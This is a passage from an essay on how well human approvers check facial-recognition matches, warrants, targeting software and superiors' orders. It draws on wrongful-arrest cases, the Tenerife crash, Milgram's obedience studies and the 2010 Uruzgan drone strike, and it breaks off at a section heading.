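Such a lineup can add little evidence of guilt, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the candidate whom detectives pick is the culprit 40 percent of the time, and a witness picks the culprit out of a lineup 70 percent of the time and an innocent lookalike 50 percent of the time. In 1,000 cases, witnesses then pick 280 culprits and 300 innocent people, so the chance that the suspect is guilty rises only from 40 to 48 percent. Now suppose police instead check phone records, which place 90 percent of the culprits but only 5 percent of the innocent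 people near the scene. That leaves 360 culprits and 30 innocent people, and the chance of guilt rises to 92 percent. The phone records help more because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

### How often police skip the check

The Post identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Only 23 gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of those, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

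These are counts of departments, so they don't mean that two-thirds of face-match arrests lacked other evidence. The arrests weren't necessarily all wrong, either. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four arrests without corroboration, and one of the four people pleaded guilty.

The Post knew of eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* that officers had not checked alibis in six of these cases and had neglected key evidence in five. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque for $1,500 on the day of the fraud, and his lawyer said police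 never checked the time of the transaction.

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), have since counted 14 wrongful arrests, including seven of the Post's eight. Adding Vernau and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence arrested in 2024, makes at least 16. Nobody knows the true total, because few departments keep records and most states do not explicitly require police to disclose that they used the software. Nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person either. Careful use can work. Federal investigators of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol gathered face matches, phone locations and social media posts, and the inquiry led to more than 1,200 convictions.

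Seven of the eight people in the Post's cases were Black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some facial recognition software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white men. When a department skips the check, the harm therefore falls more heavily on Black and Asian people.

Courts have begun to decide how much checking the law requires. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's suit against a Florence detective to go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". In Detroit, a carjacking victim picked Porcha Woodruff from a photo lineup that followed a face match, and police arrested her when she was eight months pregnant. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a judge sided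 with the officer, who had not immediately known of any evidence that would have ruled her out.

The two cases differ in other ways, but they suggest that a lineup may protect an officer in court even when it adds almost no evidence beyond the match. Detroit has partly addressed this problem. According to Yu and Wessler, a settlement with Robert Williams, another man Detroit police wrongly arrested, bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a match and a lineup. Indiana has passed a similar law.

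### A judge who sees only the application

In several of these cases a judge had signed a warrant. A judge should be a stronger approver than an army officer, since she does not work for the police and risks much less by refusing. *Unwarranted Warrants?*, a law review article on search warrants, opens with Justice Robert Jackson's 1948 explanation that American law calls for "a neutral and detached magistrate" to weigh the evidence because an officer trying to solve a crime is too eager to find grounds for a search.

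A judge reviewing a warrant application usually knows only what the police put in it. When Louisiana deputies sought warrants to arrest Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man, their affidavits cited "a credible source" and did not mention facial recognition. Biometric Update reports that the same judge signed warrants against two other people for the same theft, also on the word of "a credible source", and that deputies later recalled those warrants too.

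Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler, who represent Williams's side of the dispute, someone on a mailing list for police and private investigators ran the face search. A bank investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition software, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as a woman already under investigation in the first county. Police in those two counties therefore had less reason to suspect that all three cases rested on one search by an unnamed person. Yu and Wessler say that police also concealed the search from the court.

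Even an honestly reported facial recognition score can mislead. A detective's notes recorded a "93% match" for Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman. Dillon objects that such scores measure how alike two images are, not the chance that someone committed a crime, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that police used the match to get a warrant and concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime.

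Police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes her complaint, which alleges that police treated a facial-recognition match as probable cause, the standard of evidence an arrest requires. Lipps was in jail for nearly six months. Bank records helped to clear her, and police acknowledged errors in the investigation, according to *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* (Lacsina).

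### Three minutes per warrant

The best evidence on how closely judges read warrant applications comes from Utah, where police submit them through a statewide electronic system. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used data from that system to measure how long each review took. *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (UConn Today, 2026) calls the study the largest quantitative analysis of warrants so far.

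Judges eventually approved 98 percent of search warrant applications, and more than 93 percent on first submission. The median review took three minutes. In one case out of ten, the judge opened, reviewed and approved the warrant within 60 seconds. After accounting for length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had probably not read many of the approved warrants carefully or in full. Utah's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods.

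A 98 percent approval rate can result from careful review or from rubber-stamping. Suppose police submit 1,000 applications and judges refuse 20. If only those 20 lacked proper grounds, the judges made no mistakes, but if 200 did, the judges caught at most a tenth of them. Police also learn what judges will accept and may not submit anything weaker, so a strict judge could have almost nothing to refuse.

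That defence was stronger when applying for a warrant took more time and effort. Tech Policy Press argues that having to go to a judge and answer questions used to discourage officers who lacked strong grounds. In well over half the states, officers can now apply from anywhere with a phone signal. If this has led to more weak applications, judges should be refusing more of them than they used to.

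The review times are harder to justify. An adult who reads 240 words a minute reads about 700 words in three minutes. Judges can reasonably skip familiar standard wording, and they can refuse an incomplete application at a glance, but quick refusals don't explain the one-minute reviews in the study, which all ended in approval.

Judges rejected about five in every hundred applications at first but later approved them. This suggests a real veto if officers returned with better evidence, but not if they only changed the wording.

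A judge in Utah has no commander demanding more targets and can insist on more time. Her refusal stops a search unless the police have another legal basis for it, and she is unlikely to suffer much for refusing. She therefore has three of the four conditions for a working veto, but she often lacks the other, which is knowing what is wrong with the case. The speed of the reviews suggests that independence alone doesn't make an approver look for problems.

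### Face matching without a judge

Immigration officers can detain people in the street without asking a judge first. Since May 2025, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have been able to identify people with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), the officer photographs a person's face and the app sends the picture to a matching service run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP); if there is no match, the officer can capture fingerprints with the phone's camera. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that a match brings up the person's biographical details and any order to remove them from the country. The app draws on databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

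Whether a match can override a person's documents is disputed. Common Dreams quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, as saying ICE officials told the committee that a match is a "definitive" determination of status. By his account, an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is an alien. ICE is not known to have published such a rule. The rule would also conflict with the latest known policy of ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which bars officers from using a face match as the only basis for enforcement. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) quotes that policy.

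When the app and a document conflict, officers have good reason to check further before detaining anyone, because either can be wrong. American birth certificates carry no photograph and can be borrowed or forged, so there is some sense in trusting a face over one. But the app also makes mistakes. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a CBP official's testimony about a raid in Oregon, in which scans of one detained woman returned two different wrong names. If officers do follow the practice Thompson describes, a citizen can show them almost nothing that could change their minds.

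Mobile Fortify was also deployed before its safeguards were complete. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists the app as deployed and "high-impact", but lists ICE's testing, fail-safe and appeal process as still in progress. Thompson has proposed a bill that would restrict such apps to identification at ports of entry.

Local police who enforce immigration law for ICE have a similar app. According to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), it displays either an instruction to "not detain or arrest" or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The app launched in September 2025, according to a DHS document, and about 1,300 agencies take part in the enforcement programme. The code gives someone at ICE a chance to catch a mistake, but their review adds little if they look only at the same match. DHS told NPR that its methods are constitutional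 and respect civil liberties.

### When a rule about oversight makes things worse

Most of the departments that made arrests on a match alone had rules against doing so. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that such rules can be worse than none. He reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement.

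Green's first objection is that most research finds people unable to oversee software reliably, partly because of automation bias. His second is that when agencies assume people can, the promise of a human check makes officials and the public more willing to accept software they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable. When the software causes harm, the supplier and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. For example, in Robert Williams's case in Detroit, an image examiner for the state of Michigan wrongly picked him from hundreds of candidates. A state police spokeswoman declined to discuss the error, but told The Washington Post that the state relies on investigators to corroborate its leads.

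Whether a failed rule is worse than no rule depends on what the agency would have done without it. If a city buys face-matching software only because officers promise to check every result, and they don't, the rule helped cause the wrongful arrests. If the police would have bought the software anyway, the rule does less harm and may help a victim. Osorio's complaint, for example, relies on Florence's own policy, which treats matches only as leads. Green wants agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. That would address the first situation without taking anything away from people in the second.

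An experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports his doubts. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The recommendations came from either a system designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases whichever system it came from, so their oversight did not remove the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality. Interviews suggested that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

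The participants rejected nearly half of the advice, but their rejections did not target the discrimination. An approver who often rejects advice can therefore be as poor a safeguard as one who almost never does.

The result applies less directly to a wrongful arrest. Discrimination often becomes visible only across many decisions, so someone who reviews one applicant at a time may be unable to see it. A mistaken face match, by contrast, is an error in a single case, and an alibi or a tattoo can expose it. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reasonably concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, but this does not show how well oversight catches other errors.

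### Errors caught and questions answered

People do catch some errors. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, though it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations. The best-known evidence on child welfare comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores the risk to children named in calls to a hotline. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that when a technical fault made some scores wrong, staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though overriding the software could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, while Utah's judges and the people who received Kimberlee Williams's name had no comparable information.

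Requiring human approval also gives courts someone to question, since software cannot testify. Shute told a court that the identification of Gatlin was unreliable. Osorio can sue a named detective, who will have to explain what he checked. This does not fully answer Green, since blame may fall only on the detective and not on the people who chose the software. The questioning also comes late, as Gatlin had already spent 16 months in jail.

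A defendant also has to know that police used facial recognition before they can ask about it. Gatlin's lawyer, Brooke Lima, had never heard of police using it until she saw it mentioned in the police report. If the report had said only that someone "has been identified", as the complaint did, she might never have asked Shute about it.

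## Why subordinates do not challenge superiors

A judge in Utah who turns down a warrant is refusing a police officer who has no power over her, but most people who vet or approve strikes work for the officer who wants the strike. They may have time, a good file and a well-founded doubt, and still not mention the doubt, or raise it so gently that nobody acts on it. Pilots call the difference in rank or standing that makes a junior person reluctant to challenge a senior one an *authority gradient*. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, because cockpit recorders preserve what the junior person said.

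### Two questions at Tenerife

On 27 March 1977 a bomb at Gran Canaria's airport forced two Boeing 747s, one from the Dutch airline KLM and one from Pan Am, to divert to the nearby island of Tenerife. Later that day both had to taxi along the runway to get into position, in low cloud that hid them from the control tower. The KLM plane reached the far end and turned round to take off while the Pan Am crew were still on the runway, looking for their exit.

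PBS NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes* identifies the KLM crew as Captain Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, First Officer Klaas Meurs and Flight Engineer Willem Schreuder. Van Zanten was one of the airline's most senior instructors and had examined Meurs for his 747 qualification about two months earlier.

At first Meurs did speak up, and van Zanten listened. When Meurs said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance", van Zanten told him to ask for one, according to the transcript in *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The tower gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. While Meurs was still reading the route back, van Zanten released the brakes. Meurs ended with "we're now at takeoff", which the tower took to mean that the plane was waiting in position. He didn't mention the missing permission again.

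About 20 seconds later, as the plane gathered speed, Schreuder heard Pan Am promise to report when it was clear of the runway. "Is he not clear, then?" he asked. The captain, Van Zanten, did not catch the question, so Schreuder asked again, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" Van Zanten answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes." Nobody in the cockpit objected again. The planes collided about 13 seconds later, and 583 people died.

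Schreuder had just heard evidence that the other plane was still on the runway, but he raised it as a question, which the captain could answer from his own mistaken belief. His second attempt was no stronger. Meurs's earlier remark was much harder to dismiss because it named a missing step and told the captain to wait for it.

Spain's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) counts the captain's emphatic "Oh, yes" as part of the accident's fundamental cause. It suggests that "perhaps" his "great prestige" made it hard for the others to imagine him making such an error. The "perhaps" was justified, since everyone on the KLM plane had died. Schreuder may have believed the answer. A few seconds earlier the tower and Pan Am had transmitted at the same time, which blurred both messages, and he could have supposed that the captain had heard something he had missed. Even so, the captain's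 standing would have mattered, because the same answer from a trainee would have reassured Schreuder less.

The FAA also faults Schreuder's "lack of insistence", but insisting was a lot to ask of a man who had only a few seconds to contradict his captain. Van Zanten was also under pressure. A new Dutch law had made captains liable to prosecution if their crews worked too long, and a delay might have forced him to abandon the flight.

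### Teaching crews to challenge

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. Investigators concluded that the other two crew members had either failed to grasp how little fuel remained or failed to make the captain understand it. NASA held a workshop on the problem the next year, and in 1981 United introduced the first full course in what became *crew resource management*, which trains a crew to use everything each member knows.

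The procedure begins before the flight, when the captain briefs the crew, agrees limits for speed, height and fuel, and asks the others to speak up. One pilot flies and the other monitors, calling out any departure from those limits. Because the limits were agreed in the briefing, the monitoring pilot can report a number without questioning the captain's skill. The captain has to acknowledge the call and either correct the problem or explain. Afterwards the crew discusses what each person saw and when they said it.

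If the captain doesn't respond, the junior pilot raises the concern in stages. One common scheme has four stages. The last column of the table applies them to Tenerife, and its wording after the first row is invented.

| Stage | What the junior person does | What Schreuder could have said |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks about whatever looks wrong | "Is he not clear, then?" |
| Alert | States the fact and the danger | "Pan Am is still on the runway." |
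| Challenge | Asks for a specific action | "Captain, stop until the tower confirms." |
| Emergency | Orders the action, or takes it if the rules allow | "Stop!" |

Schreuder probed twice and never reached the second stage. During a take-off, he would have needed to go straight to the last stage. Many airlines now let either pilot call off a landing, and the other must climb away before discussing it. This gives the junior pilot a real veto, because he doesn't have to win an argument first.

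Charlotte Linde's *The Quantitative Study of Communicative Success* (1988), an analysis of recordings from accidents and flight simulators, found that crew members softened their words more when they spoke to a superior, and that softened suggestions were more likely to fail.

It is less certain whether training makes subordinates more likely to challenge superiors. In *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (2008), Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found large improvements in attitudes and behaviour and moderate ones in knowledge. They could not establish an effect on accidents, which are too rare to compare easily.

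Hospitals have borrowed the method and can test it with staged emergencies. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009), May Pian-Smith and colleagues put 40 trainee anaesthetists through a simulated case, taught them to repeat an unanswered challenge and then act, and ran a second case. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively the second time, but the study had no untrained comparison group, so practice could explain some of the gain. In a stricter test, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), Daniel Raemer and colleagues randomly assigned 71 qualified anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. The workshop made no detectable difference to whether they spoke up.

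The most encouraging result comes from real operations at 108 American veterans' hospitals, which Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied during the introduction of a programme based on crew resource management. Annual surgical deaths fell 18 percent in the 74 hospitals that had started the programme and 7 percent in the 34 that had not. The hospitals weren't chosen at random, and the programme included checklists and briefings, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from juniors speaking up. The programme also trained surgeons and nurses together. A workshop for juniors alone doesn't change how seniors respond, which may be why the workshop in the randomised test achieved so little.

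### What Milgram's volunteers did

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience at Yale in 1961 and 1962. For the one he published as *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men for what they thought was research on memory. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher". The "learner", an accomplice, sat strapped to a chair in the next room. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher was told to press the next of 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. At 300 and 315 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after that he stopped responding. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a grey coat used four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

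Twenty-six of the 40 men, or 65 percent, continued to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Yale students who read a description had predicted that about 1 percent would reach the end. Many of the men sweated, trembled or groaned but kept pressing the switches. An approver who looks unhappy about a strike may likewise still approve it.

Milgram then varied the conditions, and obedience changed a great deal. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the counts from his archive. In the baseline version, in which the learner cried out, 25 of 40 participants went to the end.

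- When the experimenter left the room and the teacher could deal with him only by telephone, the number fell to 9 of 40. Milgram reported that some of the others assured him they were raising the voltage while they pressed the lowest switch.
- When two accomplices, posing as fellow teachers, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 real volunteers continued to 450 volts, or 10 percent.
- When two experimenters gave opposite orders, 4 of 20 continued.
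- When nobody ordered an increase and the teacher chose the voltage himself, 1 of 40 reached the top.

Nearness to the victim also mattered. Samples of 20 or 40 leave wide margins of error, but a fall from 25 to 4 is far too large to be due to chance.

The experiments have serious faults. Haslam and colleagues note that tape recordings show the experimenter often went beyond the four phrases, so some men faced more pressure than Milgram described. Others may have seen through the deception. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) uses an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant and reports that in 18 of the 23 variations, the men who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than the rest. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* adds that most obedient subjects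 justified themselves by saying they hadn't thought the learner was really being harmed.

Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reject this criticism in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They argue that volunteers overwhelmingly told Milgram they had believed the set-up, that obedient and defiant volunteers reported similar levels of belief, and that people who knew it was fake would have had no reason to be so distressed. They also count 20 replications, some closer to the original than others. The interviews deserve some caution, because a man who has just pressed the last switch has a motive to say he suspected a trick. The 65 percent figure probably slightly overstates how many people would knowingly harm someone, but disbelief doesn't easily explain why two colleagues' refusal made such a difference.

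Researchers also disagree about why people obey. Milgram thought people under authority stop feeling responsible and carry out another person's wishes. *Shock Treatment* argues against this idea of blind obedience, partly by drawing on historical research showing that Nazi officials knew what they were doing and believed in it. Jerry Burger's replication gives the argument some support, since Burger and colleagues later reported that no volunteer continued after hearing the experimenter's fourth phrase, the only one that sounds like a plain order. On this view, subordinates go along because they share the superior's purpose, and an analyst who wants to protect soldiers on the ground may suppress a doubt without fearing the commander.

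Ethics rules now prevent a full repeat of Milgram's obedience experiment. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. He chose that point because 79 percent of Milgram's subjects who passed it had gone to the end. Seventy percent of Burger's volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's comparable experiment. In Grzyb and Dolinski's *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), 36 of 40 people in the usual role went to 150 volts. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed in earlier experiments with real but tolerable shocks.

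Burger also tested whether seeing a peer refuse would lead volunteers to stop. Those who watched one accomplice refuse were about as likely to continue as those who saw nobody refuse. The accomplice quit at 90 volts, before the learner had demanded release, whereas Milgram's two accomplices quit later, one after the other. People may need to see more than one person refuse, or see a clear reason for the refusal, before they refuse too. It is therefore unsafe to assume that one colleague's objection will lead others to object.

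People with military training can still refuse orders. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* tested 53 officer cadets with a procedure designed to allow more disobedience. In one part of the experiment, 62 percent of the cadets refused at least a tenth of the orders to shock someone, compared with 75 percent of civilians. But the person giving the orders was not the cadets' commanding officer, so the result is weak evidence of how rank affects obedience.

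### What the nurses knew

Two hospital experiments come closer to a working hierarchy. In Charles Hofling and colleagues' *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), an unknown "doctor" telephoned nurses on duty and told each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of Astroten, a drug the researchers had invented. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules barred nurses from acting on such a telephone order. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses prepared the dose and were on their way to the patient when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would not have given the drug.

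In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson changed the situation. Their caller used the name of a real surgeon at the hospital and ordered Valium, which the nurses knew well, at about three times the normal dose. The nurses could talk to colleagues, and 16 of the 18 refused to give the Valium.

A nurse who knows Valium can see that a dose is wrong and explain why, but a nurse told to give Astroten had only the label to set against a doctor who presumably understood the drug. If a colleague agrees that the dose looks wrong, the nurse no longer objects alone. Rank and Jacobson used a familiar drug and also let nurses consult each other, and nurses may have become more assertive in the intervening decade, so the studies can't show whether knowledge or consultation mattered more. The samples are too small to measure the effect precisely,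 but the difference is large, with 21 of 22 nurses complying in the Astroten study and 2 of 18 in the Valium study.

Most of Milgram's volunteers defied an experimenter who gave orders by telephone, but most of the nurses in Hofling's study obeyed a doctor who did the same. The volunteers would never see the experimenter again, whereas nurses have to work with doctors every day and can get in trouble for ignoring them. A commander on another continent has the same continuing power over a crew, so distance alone is unlikely to protect a subordinate's judgement.

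### How a child became an adolescent

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team was operating near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. A few miles away, three vehicles were carrying about 30 people along a road. A Predator drone crew at an air base in Nevada followed them on video. Analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat room. The crew passed information by radio to the team's air controller, who briefed the ground commander, the officer with authority to approve a strike.

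David Cloud's *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reconstructs the Predator crew's conversation from the official transcript. The screeners reported at least one child. The camera operator demanded a still image because he didn't think children would be out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screeners had not written "possible" and complained that they were quicker to call something a child than a rifle. The crew then passed the report on as two possible children and a possible rifle.

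Later the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, and the crew answered that they were closer to adolescents. A toddler in a car suggests a family on a journey, but an adolescent boy might be a fighter, so the new word removed most of the warning's force. This could happen without anyone having to lie, because each person adjusted the message slightly towards their existing belief that the convoy was manoeuvring to attack the Americans.

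The commander approved the strike, and helicopters fired on the vehicles. The Americans counted 15 or 16 men dead, while village elders counted 23 dead, including two boys aged three and four. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the army's investigation, found that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles. He blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" by the Predator crew. He also blamed command posts that had failed to give the commander evidence that the convoy was not a threat.

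The screeners spoke up, and they were not the crew's direct subordinates, so this was not a simple case of juniors keeping silent. But they had low standing in the conversation. They took part through a chat room, with no say over the strike and no way to reach the man who would decide it. In the four-stage scheme, they gave an alert but could not take it further. More assertiveness training would have helped them little, because people further up the chain could still reword whatever they wrote.

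Warnings can easily be weakened as they pass through a long chain, even when most people behave well. If a report passes through three people and each preserves its full force 80 percent of the time, it reaches the approver intact only 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). A better arrangement would send a screener's report of a child to the approver in the original words and with the original image. The crew could add their disagreement but could not edit the report. There was time for this at Uruzgan, where the crew had been watching for hours.

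### When the commander has already agreed

An analyst who contradicts a targeting program is often contradicting a commander too, even though the program has no rank and should in principle be easier to challenge than a colonel. The commander may have chosen the cut-off score, adopted the list or initialed the recommendation before the analyst saw the output. When the Israeli army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence, a reviewer who rejected many names would have been questioning that decision as well as the software.

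No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether subordinates are less likely to challenge a machine when a superior endorses it, so what follows is inference. The nearest evidence is that the West Point cadets were swayed more by an adviser described as extensively tested, but no superior officer had vouched for it. In Milgram's work, people found it easier to stop when two experimenters disagreed, which suggests that stopping would be harder when a machine and a commander agree.

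Software could also make dissent easier. A subordinate may find it more comfortable to tell a commander "The system is using an old photograph" than "You have picked the wrong building", and the commander can then change his mind without embarrassment. This only works before he has committed himself, because once he has signed the approval, the same remark implies that he failed to check the photograph's date.

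A commander's endorsement is useful evidence if he looked at something the approver has not seen, such as an informant's report. If he read only the machine's summary, his endorsement adds no evidence for the strike but still makes it harder to refuse. The approver should therefore be able to see what the endorsement was based on, and should ideally record a judgement before learning of it. The luggage experiment supports recording a judgement before seeing machine advice, and it seems reasonable to do the same with a superior's opinion.

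When officers decide a verdict in an American court-martial, they vote by secret written ballot to protect the junior members, and the most junior of them counts the votes. A secret ballot can't protect a lone approver, because the commander will know who refused. But the commander can still wait to give his own view until the approver has given theirs.

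## Distance from the person harmed

At Uruzgan, the commander who relied on other people's reports was a few miles from the convoy, while the drone crew that could see it was more than 7,000 miles away. Remote weapons have separated being near someone from being able to see them, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of distance. *Physical distance* is how far the approver is from the person harmed. *Sensory distance* is how little the approver sees and hears of that person. *Causal distance* is how many steps and other people come between the approval and the death.

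| Position | Physical distance | What the person sees or hears | Steps before the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier with a rifle | Yards | The target's face, voice and fall | None |
| Drone crew | Often thousands of miles | Hours or days of video, often including the aftermath | Few or none |
| Commander approving one strike | A few miles to another continent | A spoken report, sometimes video | A crew must fire |
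| Reviewer of a list of names | Varies | A name and a score, perhaps a recorded voice | Several people and programs, over hours or weeks |

### Milgram's nearness series

Four versions of Milgram's obedience experiment brought the learner steadily closer to the volunteer. Haslam and colleagues list how many of the 40 volunteers in each version continued to 450 volts:

- 26 (65 percent) when the learner was in another room and only pounded on the wall
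- 25 (62.5 percent) when he was in another room and cried out
- 16 (40 percent) when he was in the same room
- 12 (30 percent) when the volunteer had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate

Hearing the learner cry out made almost no difference to obedience when volunteers could already hear pounding. In a pilot study where the learner made no sound, every volunteer continued to the maximum shock, according to Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*, a textbook summary. The silent version is the closest to reading a file, though a pilot study is weak evidence.

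The series can't separate the effects of physical and sensory distance, because a learner in the same room was both closer and visible. Milgram also ran the versions at different times and compared them afterwards, so other differences between them could explain some of the results, as the psychologist Tomasz Grzyb points out in Medical Xpress (2024). Haslam and colleagues partly addressed this by pooling 21 versions, with 740 volunteers. Obedience still tended to be lower when the learner was nearer, even after they allowed for the other differences they could identify. The overall trend is therefore fairly secure, but the gap between 16 and 12 volunteers could easily be chance.

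In a little-known version of Milgram's experiment, the learner was still in another room but was a friend or relative of the volunteer. Only 3 of 20 volunteers continued to the highest shock. A personal tie seems to have reduced obedience more than seeing or touching the learner did, and an approver almost never has such a tie to the person whose file they review.

### The volunteer who only read the questions

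In another version, the volunteer read out the memory test while an accomplice, posing as a second volunteer, pressed the switches. The learner was as far away as in the baseline version and cried out just as much. 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end, compared with 25 of 40 when they pressed the switches themselves.

Most of the difference seems to come from leaving the harmful act to somebody else. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that volunteers who did this excused themselves by saying the responsibility lay with the man at the switch. The accomplices' willingness to continue may also have contributed, but probably only a little, because 29 of 40 volunteers reached the top when accomplices urged them to go on pressing the switches themselves.

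This version is closer to an approver's position than the touch version. An approver does a job that the procedure needs, and someone else then fires the missile. The comparison is still imperfect, because Milgram's volunteers could tell themselves that the shocks would continue without them, whereas an approver has the formal power to stop the strike. That power could make an approver feel more responsible. It could also make it easier for everyone to shift blame, since the pilot can point to the approval and the approver can blame the analyst, the software or the pilot. No published experiment seems to have given volunteers only the job of authorising harm that someone else would carry out.

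### Killing ladybirds by video link

Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues tested remote killing in 2017. They showed students a machine that appeared to grind up insects and gave each student ten ladybirds in clear capsules. The students had to send at least two into the grinder and could send all ten. The machine was fake, and no ladybirds died. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, the 317 students either sat two feet from the machine or worked it from another room, where they saw and heard it by video link.

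Students in the other room killed more ladybirds. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) reports that it made little difference whether they believed the machine was in California or across the continent in Virginia. Rutchick's team concluded that the effect came more from psychological remoteness than from physical distance.

Joshua Greene and colleagues had found something similar with hypothetical cases in a 2009 study, which KMUW (2013) applied to the American debate about drones. In these cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone drops a man from a footbridge into its path. About 31 percent of participants approved of pushing him by hand, and 33 percent approved of pushing him with a pole. When a switch opened a trapdoor beneath him, 59 percent approved if the switch was beside him and 63 percent if it was further away. Participants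 objected more to using muscular force than to using a switch, and distance made little difference.

The ladybird experiment is limited because killing an insect is a small matter for most people and the volunteers were all students. Neither account of the study reports how many more insects the remote groups killed, so the effect could be modest. The students who killed more also reported fewer bad feelings, but this may only mean that students who were less bothered by killing insects killed more of them.

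The bigger problem with applying this experiment to approvers is that every student operated the machine personally, so causal distance didn't vary. Even the remote students saw and heard the grinder, and someone approving a name usually sees and hears much less.

### The interface as a moral buffer

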